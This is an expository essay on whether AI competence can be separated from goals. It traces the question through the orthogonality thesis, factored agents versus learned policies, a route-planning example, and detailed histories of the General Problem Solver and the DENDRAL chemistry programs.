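# Does competence depend on goal-specific knowledge? General problem solvers, expert systems and modern AI

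## What it means to separate competence from goals

Each artificial intelligence (AI) system works toward some outcome, such as a proof, a diagnosis, a won game or a reply that a user finds helpful. That outcome is its goal, and its competence is how well the system achieves it. AI researchers have long asked whether a capable system could take on a different goal and stay capable. The answer matters to a hospital that wants to use a program for a second purpose, and to anyone who worries about a powerful system with a bad goal and wants to know how replacing the goal would affect the system's abilities.

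The early history of AI seems to show that competence depends on goal-specific knowledge. Early researchers looked for *general methods*, problem-solving procedures that use little knowledge of any one domain, but the programs they built around them, such as the General Problem Solver of 1957, turned out to be weak. Newell (1980) described one such disappointment in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a way of mechanising first-order logic, and researchers believed that they had a general-purpose reasoning engine. Within about five years they saw that it could neither prove theorems that people find hard nor do other work, such as planning for robots, and the slogan of the reaction was "uniform procedures will not work".

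Specialist knowledge did work in *expert systems*, programs that solve problems in a narrow field using knowledge from human specialists, usually written as if-then rules. By the late 1980s there were thousands of them. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) summarizes this experience in a "Knowledge Principle", which states that when a system performs very well, it does so mainly because of the knowledge it contains about its particular domain. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that for many useful tasks, a system needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to reach the level of a competent practitioner. The procedures that applied the rules were simple.

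General methods never disappeared, however, since even a rule base needs a procedure for applying its rules. In *A Universal Weak Method* (1983), Laird and Newell observed that "weak methods", Newell's name for general methods, occur throughout AI systems and may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. They proposed a way of organising knowledge so that suitable search behaviour follows from whatever a system knows about its task.

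### Needing chemistry, and needing it for one purpose

The Knowledge Principle does not imply the stronger claim that an ability is tied to the purpose for which someone first acquired it, and a few definitions show why.

*Competence* is how well a system solves the problems people give it, and how much time and computation it needs to do so. The definition includes time and computation because a program with unlimited time could solve any finite problem by search, with hardly any knowledge. A *goal* is the outcome that people set or train a system to bring about, such as a target state, a reward or a win condition. *Domain knowledge* is knowledge of one subject area, such as chemistry, regardless of how it is used. *Goal-specific knowledge* is knowledge in a form that helps with one goal and loses most of its usefulness when the goal changes.

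A chemist who identifies unknown compounds has to know which chemical bonds break easily. So does a colleague who makes compounds, and so does another who has to destroy a stockpile of nerve agent. The first chemist might also write a rule to report a ketone whenever her instrument shows a certain pattern of peaks. That rule is based on the same chemistry, but it is of little use to someone who wants to make a ketone.

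So the statement that an expert needs chemistry could be true for two reasons. A single body of knowledge, *K*, might serve every goal in chemistry, or each goal *g* might require its own body of knowledge, *K*<sub>*g*</sub>, which is nearly useless for the others. We would expect expert systems to succeed in either case, so their success doesn't show which is true. In most real cases the bodies of knowledge will partly overlap, and we can find out how much only by changing the goal.

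Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that only a small portion of knowledge can apply across domains without losing most of its power. They were, if anything, optimistic about reusing knowledge for a second goal within the same domain. They wanted much of the knowledge in a system to be explicit, partly because builders can never be sure in advance how they will use it later.

The idea of separating competence from goals goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote in the *Metaphysics* that heat can only heat, whereas "the medical art can produce both disease and health" (in the translation hosted by IntraText). A physician and a poisoner draw on the same understanding of the body for opposite goals. A treatment protocol, which pairs each illness with a drug, is more like heat because it is designed only for curing.

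Newell built the separation into his account of what knowledge is. He described an agent as having a body, a store of knowledge and a set of goals, with the goals distinct from the rest of the knowledge. If the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. On this description, a new goal changes the agent's behaviour without requiring new knowledge. Newell acknowledged that the description is an approximation and leaves out how a system stores what it knows. He wrote that one could imagine the knowledge as a giant table with an entry for every combination of goal, action and state of the world, but the table would be infinite, so a real system has to produce entries as it needs them. Anyone who describes a system in Newell's terms has therefore assumed that its competence is separable from its goals. Whether this is true of a particular machine depends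 on how the machine stores its knowledge.

### Separable in design, separable at runtime

In the blog post *orthogonality is expensive*, AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of separability. *Design-time separability* means that a capable system can be built for any given goal, just as a toolmaker can forge a fixed spanner for any size of nut. *Runtime separability* means that one finished system can take on a new goal and stay capable, as an adjustable spanner does when it is reset for a different nut.

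Design-time separability is close to what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated it as the claim that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal, however intelligent it is. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy.

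Millidge used the word "orthogonality" for the runtime property too, but when a commenter objected, he agreed that he needed a better name and suggested "well factoredness". The name fits the design he had in mind, a *factored agent*, whose world model, planner and goal are separate parts that can each be replaced without changing the others. The *world model* predicts what follows from each action, without marking any result as the desired one. To choose an action, the planner gives candidate plans to the world model, which returns their predicted consequences. A reward function, which expresses the goal as a number, ranks those consequences, and the planner picks the plan whose consequences rank highest. With a different reward function, the planner can choose a different plan from the same predictions.

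Many modern systems work differently. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. This often produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation, or a *value function*, an estimate of how much future reward follows from a situation. Either one is fitted to a particular reward. The policy runs without the reward once training is over, so changing the reward function has no effect on behaviour until the system trains again. *Orthogonality is expensive* adds that a policy fitted to one reward may perform very badly under another.

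A policy of this kind is an *amortised solution*, an answer computed or learned in advance and stored so that using it requires no search. Millidge argues that engineers accept the loss of flexibility because full separability takes a lot of computation. The loss can affect the information a system keeps as well as the actions it stores. In the original deep Q-learning systems, which learned directly from reward without a separate world model, the network kept only the information that mattered for its reward and could not recover the rest later.

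Language models complicate the distinction between design and runtime. They first learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers then shape their behaviour through further training, called *post-training*. This looks like a change at runtime because the model already exists, but the developers are altering the model itself, much as a toolmaker might reforge a spanner.

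### A city with 10,000 junctions

Newell's giant table is infinite for the world as a whole. For a small enough world one can count the entries.

A driver in a city with 10,000 junctions, each with four roads leading out, wants the fastest way to the central station. She could use a table of 10,000 entries that lists the next junction to drive to from each junction, with "stop" as the entry for the station. This table is a policy. The driver doesn't have to plan, because somebody planned the routes beforehand. But the table is nearly useless if she wants to go to the airport instead. A taxi firm whose cars may have to reach any junction needs a table for each destination, which makes 10,000 tables with 100 million entries in total.

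A map instead lists the four roads at each junction, where each one leads and how long it takes. That makes 40,000 road entries, 2,500 times fewer than the taxi firm's tables, and none of them specifies a trip's destination. Each trip therefore requires a search. The procedure starts from the driver's position and keeps extending the quickest partial route it has found, one road at a time, until the quickest of these routes ends at the destination. On a long trip it may examine most of the map.

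Now the aim changes from the fastest route to the most scenic one. All 100 million table entries reflect the old aim, and the tables contain neither travel times nor scenery from which to work out new entries. With the map, the driver replaces each road's travel time with a penalty for ugliness and leaves the roads and the search procedure alone. The driver needs a penalty because a search for the largest total of scenery would go round a pretty loop for ever. Even a replaceable goal must therefore be in a form that the planner can use. This method works only if the mapmakers recorded scenery. Otherwise, someone has to go out and look at the roads before a search can find the scenic route.

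| | Table for one destination | Tables for every destination | Map with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in store | 10,000 | 100 million | 40,000 |
| Work during a trip | One look-up per junction | One look-up per junction | One search, over at most 40,000 road entries |
| New destination | A new table | A switch to another table | Another search |
| Scenic aim, scenery on record | 10,000 new entries, worked out from a map | 100 million new entries, worked out from a map | 40,000 new penalties |
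| Scenic aim, scenery never recorded | A survey of the roads | A survey of the roads | A survey of the roads |

The bottom row matters for discussions of world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need not reproduce every detail of reality, only selected properties that bear on its intended purpose. Purposes therefore shape a model when someone decides what to record, before anyone has named a goal. A map favors none of the goals that can be expressed in terms of its contents, but it can't be used to express any others.

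The same introduction says that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. In the city example, a policy contains only part of the map. The single table for the station lists one road out of each junction, so it reveals at most a quarter of the map's road entries. The full set of 10,000 tables reveals every road that appears on any of its fastest routes. It doesn't reveal travel times or the roads that are never the fastest way to anywhere, which may well include the lane along the river.

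*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a much more general result of this sort. Any agent that falls only a limited distance short of the best possible performance, over a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that recovers an approximation of this model from the agent's policy, and the approximation improves as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. This makes the contrast between a policy and a factored agent less sharp, because a policy that handles many goals contains a world model even though nobody built one as a separate part. The theorem requires diverse goals, so it gives no such guarantee for an agent that has learned to do only one thing, whose competence is most in doubt when the goal changes.

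### Three sizes of change

"A new task" can mean very different things, and a good deal of disagreement about flexibility comes from mixing them up.

The smallest change is a new instance of the same problem, such as another sample for the chemist or another starting street for the driver. A larger one is *retargeting*, which means giving an existing system a new goal in a domain it already handles, such as making a compound instead of identifying one. The largest is a new domain, such as diagnosing infections. There the issue is *transfer*, which means using what a system learned on one task or domain to do better on another. A system that is easy to retarget can still fail completely to transfer to a new domain. In a different city, for example, the driver's search procedure still works, but the old map is useless.

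Whether a task is a new goal or just another instance of the same goal depends on which inputs the builders allowed to vary. A new destination is just another instance for the map with its search, but it is a new goal for the table that leads to the station, and the table fails. A report of success on "new goals" therefore means little until we know which inputs the system could accept from the start.

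These differences matter in practice to engineers who write route planners for real road networks, because drivers want to avoid ferries or prefer motorways and will not wait long for an answer. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015), a survey, describes a method called customizable route planning that lies between the table and the map. It does much of the preparatory work on the road network alone, before anyone has chosen a metric, the rule that gives each road its cost. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026) sets out the same division formally. One function turns a road network into a data structure that is independent of any metric. A customisation step adapts that structure to a particular metric. A query function takes the adapted structure and two junctions and returns the best cost or route. A new trip requires only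 a query, a new aim requires customisation as well, and a new road network requires all three steps.

To give the system a new aim, the engineers kept the metric-independent structure and changed the cost function. According to *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, applying a new cost function took roughly 370 milliseconds on 12 processor cores, and query speed afterwards hardly depended on the choice of function. Achieving this speed took careful design, and the 2026 paper still describes it as challenging to find a structure that adapts quickly to each new metric and answers queries quickly under all of them.

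## The General Problem Solver, 1957 to 1969

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that kept its problem-solving procedure, its description of the subject area and the goal of each problem separate. GPS came close to being a factored agent, so it offers an early test of whether a program can take on new goals and stay competent.

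Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, had no such division. It produced its first proof on 9 August 1956, and all of its methods and knowledge were specific to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", as Laird and Rosenbloom explain in AI Magazine's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a history of Newell's research. The three men also wanted a theory of human thinking, and because the same person can prove a theorem and plan a journey, they did not want a separate program for each subject. They studied records of people thinking aloud over logic problems, and saw that people often chose a step because it would bring them closer to the goal. Newell later called GPS "the first program to have pretensions to generality", on the grounds that it separated the structure for solving problems from the structure for describing a task.

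*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) outlines the design. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) gives the clearest account of the inner workings. It covers one version in enough detail to give the number of words of computer memory each part took up.

### Means-ends analysis

The general method in GPS was *means-ends analysis*, which chooses actions (the means) by how well they reduce the differences between the present state and the goal (the end). It works as follows:

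1. Compare the present state with the target. If they match, stop.
2. If they differ, pick the most important difference, using an order of importance that a programmer has supplied.
3. Look up that difference in a *table of connections*, which pairs each difference with the operators that can reduce it. An *operator* is an action that changes one state into another, such as a rule of logic or a boat trip.
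4. If the operator's conditions hold, apply it and go back to step 1 with the new state. If they don't hold, make it a subgoal to bring them about, and use the same method on the subgoal.

Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. The traveller can't board a plane yet because she isn't at the airport and has no ticket. Getting to the airport therefore becomes a subgoal, which involves a shorter distance and a different operator, such as a taxi ride.

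GPS had three types of goal, which corresponded to these steps. A *transform* goal was to turn one object into another, a *reduce* goal was to lessen a particular difference, and an *apply* goal was to use a particular operator. Each type could create goals of the other types, so a run built a tree of goals, which the program worked on one at a time.

Newell's example was a small logic problem in which GPS had to transform "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". Three rule applications are enough: swap the two halves of the statement, replace "if not P then Q" with the equivalent "P or Q", and swap P and Q. Each one removes a difference between the current statement and the target. Before GPS began on the problem, the computer ran 35,592 cycles of its programming language to convert the problem, the rules and the target into the program's internal form.

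### Six people and one boat

The other subject this version of GPS could handle was the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them.

The top goal is to transform the starting arrangement, with everyone on the left bank, into one with everyone on the right. GPS compares the two arrangements and finds people on the wrong bank, a difference that the table of connections pairs with a crossing. Suppose GPS sends two cannibals over. Three missionaries and one cannibal are now on the left, with two cannibals and the boat on the right. GPS then sets a new goal, to transform this arrangement into the target.

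Since people remain on the left, the relevant operator is another crossing to the right, but the boat is already there. GPS therefore sets a subgoal to bring the boat back, which someone must row. If both cannibals return, the puzzle is back at its starting arrangement, and the next goal is the same as the top goal, to transform that arrangement into the target. A program with no record of its goals could repeat this loop forever. GPS compares the new goal with its existing ones, finds the duplicate and looks for another way to return the boat, such as sending one cannibal alone.

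The solution takes 11 crossings. The sixth is awkward because a missionary and a cannibal have to row back together, which raises the number of people on the left bank from two to four. A procedure that accepted a move only if it brought more people to the right bank would fail at the second crossing, when someone has to row the boat back. Means-ends analysis allows these return trips because they serve the subgoal of moving the boat.

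This is a modest achievement, however, because a program could solve the puzzle by trying every legal move. The people and the boat can be in only 32 arrangements, counting the missionaries as interchangeable and the cannibals likewise, and just 20 of these are safe. GPS also does not solve the puzzle the way people do. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) cites a 1974 study by the psychologist Greeno, who found that people work forward in short runs of correct moves and do not build a stack of subgoals.

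### What a person had to supply

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed five things that GPS requires before it can go to work. For the river puzzle, they would be:

- a description of the solution, or a test for it: everyone is on the right bank
- terms for describing states: the number of missionaries and cannibals on each bank, and the position of the boat
- operators and their conditions: one or two people cross, and no missionaries end up outnumbered
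- differences and tests to detect them: the wrong number of people on a bank, or the boat on the wrong side
- a table of connections between the differences and the operators.

The differences also had to be ranked by importance. Adding a new subject to GPS-2-2 took more work than this list suggests, since Newell's instructions for doing so cover 18 separate lists and routines.

Only the description of the solution has to change when the goal changes. Suppose the missionaries now want to leave the cannibals behind, with all three missionaries on the right bank and the cannibals and the boat on the left. The same crossings are legal, and the same table shows what to do about a boat on the wrong side. GPS needs a new target and nothing else. (The new target happens to lie eight crossings along the route to the old one.)

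Newell's figures show roughly how much was required. He called the general part of the program the core and the part for each subject a *task environment*.

| Part of GPS-2-2 | Words of memory | New target, same subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4,700 | Kept | Kept |
| Task environment | 2,100 for logic, 900 for the river puzzle | Kept | Replaced |
| Target | About 30 for a logical expression | Replaced | Replaced |

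For logic, the core and the task environment together took up 6,800 words, so a new target amounted to less than half of one percent of the program. A new subject required a much larger addition and reused only the core. When GPS switched subjects, a routine erased the old subject's lists and routines from memory so that the program would not use them by mistake. GPS was therefore easy to retarget, but only its general method transferred between domains.

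Ohlsson objects that GPS was not really independent of its tasks, because the table of connections was crucial and someone had to create a new one for each type of task. This is a good reason to doubt that the general method supplied most of the competence. But it doesn't show that the competence was specific to a goal, because each type of task was a whole subject, such as logic, and one table served every goal within it.

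Simon discussed a broader version of the objection, that the real problem solving happens when someone structures the problem, before the program starts. He and Newell had replied that, if so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the later ones would already have their structure. A student's tenth logic exercise can still be hard, so the reply refutes the extreme claim that structuring is all of problem solving. But Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured. He thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that no problem is well structured until somebody has formalised it for a problem solver.

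A puzzle that Newell and Simon studied at length shows how much a good description helps. Each letter stands for a different digit, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver is told at the start that D is 5. The last column then gives T = 0 and carries 1. In the next column, L + L + 1 must end in the digit R, so R is odd. Since 5 and 0 are taken, this cuts the possible values of R from eight to four without any guessing. A program can draw this conclusion only if its description of the puzzle includes carries and the distinction between odd and even. Laird and Rosenbloom point out that including them makes the puzzle easier, although the goal and the rules of arithmetic stay the same. With GPS, a programmer had to decide what the description would include.

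### When the order of differences works

The order of importance among differences can decide whether means-ends analysis succeeds. In *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS*, Ernst (1969) used a formal model of problem solving to work out conditions under which the method is sure to succeed. In outline, it must be possible to rank the differences so that once GPS has removed a difficult one, the operators for the easier ones will not bring it back.

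The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a ranking of this kind. Three discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the solver has to move them all to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The right ranking treats a misplaced large disc as the most important difference. GPS has to move the two smaller discs out of the way before it can move the largest, so moving them becomes a subgoal. Once the largest disc is in place it can stay there, because the smaller discs can move on and off it freely. The same reasoning applies to the middle disc, and the puzzle takes seven moves. With the opposite ranking, GPS would put the smallest disc on the target peg first and then have to take it off again so that the others could go there.

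This ranking is knowledge about discs and pegs, and a program without it does much worse. The three discs have 27 legal arrangements, and a program that uses the largest-first ranking can get from any of them to any other, although not always by the shortest route. So in this small domain the same knowledge serves every goal of the form "reach this arrangement".

The river puzzle has no such convenient ranking. Each crossing to the right leaves the boat on the wrong side for the next trip, and each return brings at least one person back to the left. GPS can still find the solution, but its differences are a less reliable guide, so it relies more on search and on its check for repeated goals.

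### Ernst and Newell's experiment

By the mid-1960s GPS had handled only three kinds of problem, including logic and the river puzzle, although it was intended to be general. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) tried to find out how far the program could be extended. They held its problem-solving methods fixed and widened its *representation*, the forms in which it could accept objects, operators and goals. They could then attribute any gain or loss in ability to the way the program represented its tasks.

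GPS-2-2 already showed the need for a wider representation. Its logic operators were patterns that turned an expression of one form into an expression of another. A boat trip is awkward to express this way, so the river puzzle had a special routine for the crossings.

Ernst and Newell's book *GPS* (1969), which grew out of a 1966 thesis at Carnegie, describes 11 tasks that the program worked on. They included two river crossings, the Tower of Hanoi, and puzzles about turning over coins, measuring water with jugs and getting a monkey to some bananas. The program also worked on integrals, theorems in predicate logic, the grammatical analysis of sentences and the continuation of letter series. The last task was to find a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, by counting the bridges that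 meet at each piece of land. A search through possible walks can only try them until none are left. Euler's proof required a different description of the problem, which GPS could not produce.

The new version of GPS handled a wider range of problems but could no longer solve many of the logic problems that GPS-2-2 had solved. Although the methods were the same, the differences had become too simple to guide the search. Programmers could write special routines for comparing two logical expressions in GPS-2-2, but the new version's differences had to fit a representation that also covered problems about jugs, discs and sentences.

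For example, suppose GPS must turn "P or Q" into "Q or P". If it compares the expressions one symbol at a time, it finds a P where there should be a Q and a Q where there should be a P, and neither difference indicates which rule to apply. If it compares the whole expressions, it can find that the parts are the same but in the wrong order, which identifies the rule for swapping them. When differences are too crude to single out a useful operator, GPS has to try many, and the number of operator sequences to explore grows quickly with the length of the proof.

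The loss is an early example of the trade-off between generality and power that later became a theme of work on expert systems. Ernst and Newell did not have a representation that was both broad and able to express subtle differences. Such a representation might have kept the old performance, so the loss does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

Memory was another limit. The first version of GPS had quickly outgrown the 4,096 words of its original computer, and GPS-2-2 ran on machines with about 32,000. Roughly half of that was working space, and each goal took 100 to 150 words, so there was room for at most 160 goals. Larger objects would have filled the space much sooner. If the description of a single chessboard took 1,000 words, for example, the 20 boards that could result from White's first move would have overflowed it.

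### Free to change goals, within limits

GPS could accept any target that its user could describe as a state or supply a test for. This excluded some natural goals, such as crossing the river in as few trips as possible, because the final arrangement doesn't show how many trips were made. A programmer would have to add a trip count to the description of each state and give GPS a way to keep looking for a shorter route after it had found one that worked. As with the city map that has no record of scenery, the description limits which goals a user can set.

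Within those limits, giving GPS a new goal took very little work, and the rest of the program remained useful. That is good evidence against the idea that a problem solver must have separate knowledge for each goal. It is much weaker evidence about high competence, because GPS was not an expert at any of its 11 tasks, whichever goal it was given. Most of them were puzzles that a patient adult could solve with pencil and paper.

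## DENDRAL and the trade of generality for power

In 1965 a group at Stanford University began work on DENDRAL, a set of programs for working out the structures of molecules. Unlike the General Problem Solver, DENDRAL became expert at a scientific task. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a real problem he could use to study how scientists form hypotheses. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was helping NASA plan a search for life on Mars, where a probe might find compounds that no library on Earth had catalogued.

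DENDRAL's general and specialised parts worked on the same problems, so its builders could see what each contributed. They reported their findings in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971), a paper about the design of problem solvers.

### From a bar graph to a molecule

A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a sample, breaks its molecules into fragments and records how many fragments there are of each mass. From the resulting bar graph, called a mass spectrum, a chemist tries to infer how the atoms of the original molecule fit together. Knowing which atoms are present isn't enough, because the same atoms can form different molecules, called isomers. As Lederberg notes in *How DENDRAL Was Conceived and Born*, two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen can form either ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, or methyl ether. The number of isomers grows quickly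 with the size of the molecule. Ring-free molecules with one oxygen atom and only single bonds have 7 isomers with four carbon atoms and 989 with ten.

DENDRAL had three main parts:

- The *Structure Generator* could list every isomer of a formula without repeating any. It contained rules about how many bonds each atom forms and which arrangements are unstable, but nothing about mass spectrometers.
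- The *Predictor* held the general theory of mass spectrometry. It took a complete structure and worked out the spectrum that the structure should produce, which the program then compared with the real one.
- The *Planner* held special rules for each chemical family. It interpreted the spectrum before the generator started, and restricted the generator to structures that fitted.

The rule for ketones shows how the Planner worked. In a ketone, a carbon atom with a double bond to an oxygen atom sits between two carbon chains. This carbon-oxygen group has a mass of 28, and the molecule tends to break on either side of it. In 3-hexanone, which has a mass of 100, the chains have masses of 29 and 43. Depending on which side breaks, the group stays attached to the lighter chain, forming a fragment of mass 57, or to the heavier chain, forming a fragment of mass 71. Both fragments include the group,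 so their masses add up to 128, 28 more than the mass of the molecule.

The Predictor used this fact to predict a structure's peaks. The Planner used it in reverse, looking for two peaks whose masses added up to the molecule's mass plus 28, then subtracting 28 from each to find the masses of the chains. It also checked other peaks. In the test on 3-hexanone, its rules left the generator with one structure out of a possible 91.

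The program therefore stored the same chemistry twice, in different forms for different jobs. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) worried that the two versions might contradict each other, because the program had no way to check. Even the Planner's own rules had occasionally implied that a molecule was an ethyl ketone but not a ketone.

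### A sound theory in the wrong role

The general parts could solve some problems with little help. The amino acid glycine had 38 possible structures. General rules about stability reduced these to 12, a crude version of the spectrometry theory reduced them to 8, and the Predictor ranked the correct one first. Leucine, a larger amino acid, had about 10,000 possible structures. The program narrowed these to 288 candidates, and the Predictor put the correct one in a tie for second place. With larger molecules, the generator produced too many candidates and the Predictor took too long to test each one.

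An obvious remedy was to discard bad candidates while the generator was still building them. The program already did this using the crude theory, which assumed that any bond might break, one at a time. For example, a cluster of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms has a mass of 59. If a partial structure contained that cluster and the spectrum had no peak at 59, the program abandoned every structure with the cluster. This took little computation and worked fairly well for amino acids, but the theory was too simple for other families. The team therefore tried calling the Predictor, which had a much better theory, whenever the generator needed to check a partial structure.

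The experiment failed. The Predictor was slow, and the generator called it too often. The generator also worked from the centre of a molecule outwards, but the theory was most informative about the ends, so the theory helped least at the start, when discarding a candidate would have saved the most work.

Buchanan and colleagues explain why the theory needed the ends. An ethyl group, a chain of two carbon atoms, produces a strong peak at mass 29 when it is next to the oxygen-bearing group of a ketone, but the theory predicts no peak at 29 when it is next to the oxygen atom of an ether. Without the neighbouring atoms, the theory can predict little, and almost nothing for a run of carbon atoms in the middle of a molecule.

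So a sound theory was nearly useless in a role nobody had designed it for. Part of the difficulty came from the chemistry, because a fragment's behavior depends on its surroundings, and rewriting the theory can't change that. The order in which the generator built structures was a design choice, though. The team considered starting at one end of the molecule, but this would have helped only when the program happened to choose an informative end.

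The DENDRAL team also considered the General Problem Solver's approach of proposing a structure, comparing its predicted spectrum with the real one and altering the structure to reduce the difference. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) report in their retrospective, *DENDRAL*, that they found no suitable operators. A very small change to a molecule can greatly change its spectrum, so they had no reliable way to remove one difference without creating others.

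### Fourteen million structures

The Planner avoided these problems by interpreting the spectrum once, before the search began. Its hardest tests in 1971 were on amines, a family of compounds built around a nitrogen atom. Nitrogen forms three bonds and oxygen forms two, so the rest of the molecule can be arranged in more ways around a nitrogen atom than around an oxygen atom.

The Planner could also use data from a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer to count the molecule's methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens each). The table gives some of the results for amines and one for an ether.

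| Compound | Possible structures | Left by the mass spectrum | Left after adding NMR data |
|---|---|---|---|
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |
| n-heptadecylamine | 830,219 | 124,906 | 1 |
| Tri-n-pentylamine | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| N-methyl-bis-2-ethylhexylamine | 830,219 | 2,340 | 24 |
| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |

The mass spectrum alone often left too many possible structures. For the first compound, it eliminated about 91 percent of them, but more than a million remained. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not consider this a fault in the program, since human experts would have done no better with the same spectrum.

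The methyl count ruled out so many structures because most of the remaining uncertainty was about branching in long carbon chains. The first compound has two methyl groups on its nitrogen atom and a straight chain of 18 carbon atoms. A straight chain has one methyl group, at its far end, and every branch adds another. If the chain has only one, the program can rule out every branched version. The fourth compound has branches, and the methyl count left 24 ways to arrange them.

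Amine problems took about half a second of computer time on average, while the earlier ketone and ether problems had taken a few minutes each. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised methods could be as much as 30,000 times faster than the program's most general ones. At that ratio, a problem that took half a second would take the general methods more than four hours.

DENDRAL's builders described it as an expert on some families of compounds, even compared with the best human chemists, and as a novice or worse on most of chemistry. There was little evidence from direct comparison. In a small trial that Buchanan and colleagues reported in 1969, the program solved one problem that a postdoctoral chemist got wrong. On another, it missed the correct structure, which was one of two candidates the same chemist had settled on. The program took two to five minutes per problem, and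 the chemists took 15 to 40.

### Deriving special rules from a general theory

A programmer and a chemist worked out the first family rules together at a terminal, in sessions of an hour or two. The programmer wrote down the chemist's rules, ran them on real spectra and returned with the mistakes. The rule that a ketone should show two strong peaks failed for methyl ketones, in which one of the peaks is weak or missing. The detailed hierarchy of subtypes that had worked for ketones did not work for ethers, and the team had to start again with fewer, broader subtypes. A usable set of rules for a family typically took weeks to develop.

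For later families the team wrote a program, the Planning Rule Generator, to do most of this work. A designer chose which part of the general theory to use, such as the tendency of molecules to break at certain bonds near the nitrogen or oxygen atom. The program then listed every possible arrangement of atoms around that point, up to a fixed size, and deduced from the theory which peaks each arrangement should produce. Those peaks became the conditions of the new rules. Listing the arrangements by machine was also more reliable. For amines, a program found a 31st arrangement after a chemist had written out 30 and believed the list was complete.

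The amine results in the table came from rules that the program had derived in this way. Feigenbaum and colleagues called the two uses of the theory "execute mode" and "compile mode". In execute mode, the Predictor applies the theory to one candidate structure. In compile mode, the Planning Rule Generator works out the consequences of the theory in advance and stores them as rules for a whole family. This solves part of the problem once for the whole family, much as a compiler translates a program once so that it runs quickly afterwards.

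Compiling is worthwhile when similar problems recur. Suppose that deriving the amine rules had taken a week of computer time. If each problem then took half a second instead of four hours, the rules would have saved as much time as they took to derive after about 40 problems. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared this with Simon's account of organisations, which develop standard procedures for recurring decisions and leave unusual ones to general problem solving.

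Other work on expert systems used the same analogy. *The Nature of Heuristics*, a report from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, lists specialising general rules of thumb as one way to get new ones, and compares this to compiling. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum described knowledge as "Compiled Search", because searching often takes a lot of effort and keeping the result takes little.

The amine rules were goal-specific, but the theory that produced them also produced rules for alcohols, ethers and two families of sulphur compounds, and could still predict spectra. Like the map in the city example, the theory could still be used to work out new entries when the task changed.

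### Is the trade-off a law?

Feigenbaum (1968), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the field's second decade, suggested that a kind of "law of nature" governed problem-solving programs, by which a program's power fell as the range of problems it could handle broadened and grew with the amount of task-specific information it contained. Newell wrote in 1969 that a method's power evidently falls as its generality rises. He explained that a method can exploit every condition added to the statement of a problem.

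Newell's explanation works well for a single method. The ketone rule relies on ketones containing a group of mass 28, so it can't apply to molecules without one. A method that depends on more conditions applies to fewer problems, but it can use those conditions to skip work.

But a program can contain many methods. When the team added special rules to DENDRAL, they kept the general parts, so the program became much faster on amines and could still attempt everything it had attempted before. The new rules took labour to produce and memory to store.

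A method can sometimes become both more general and more powerful. Buchanan and colleagues rewrote the Structure Generator so it could refer to a more general theory, and the new version ran about twice as fast and used about three-quarters as many instructions.

Lederberg gives another example from his work on finding which combinations of atoms add up to a given mass. Published tables took 570 pages to cover masses up to about 500, and a full set up to 1,000 would have needed about 10,000 pages. A carbon atom has a mass of exactly 12 units, so a search can use the remainder after dividing the mass by 12 and leave carbon out until the end. Using this and the rules of chemical bonding, Lederberg replaced the tables with a handbook of about 50 pages, and later with a single page and a few steps on a pocket calculator. His method was powerful because it used facts that hold for every molecule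 of this sort, so he did not have to narrow its range.

The trade-off is therefore a common pattern with an understandable cause, but not a law. The cause may simply be that specialised methods use more information about each problem. In DENDRAL this was true of the NMR data, which gave the program new information about the sample. A slow, general program with the same methyl count could also have rejected the structures that didn't match, but only after generating them.

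The special rules, however, came from the same theory that the Predictor used and applied to the same spectrum. Much of their advantage came from using that information before the search instead of after it. A program can thus become much faster without any new knowledge of its subject if someone puts the knowledge it already contains into a form that suits the task.

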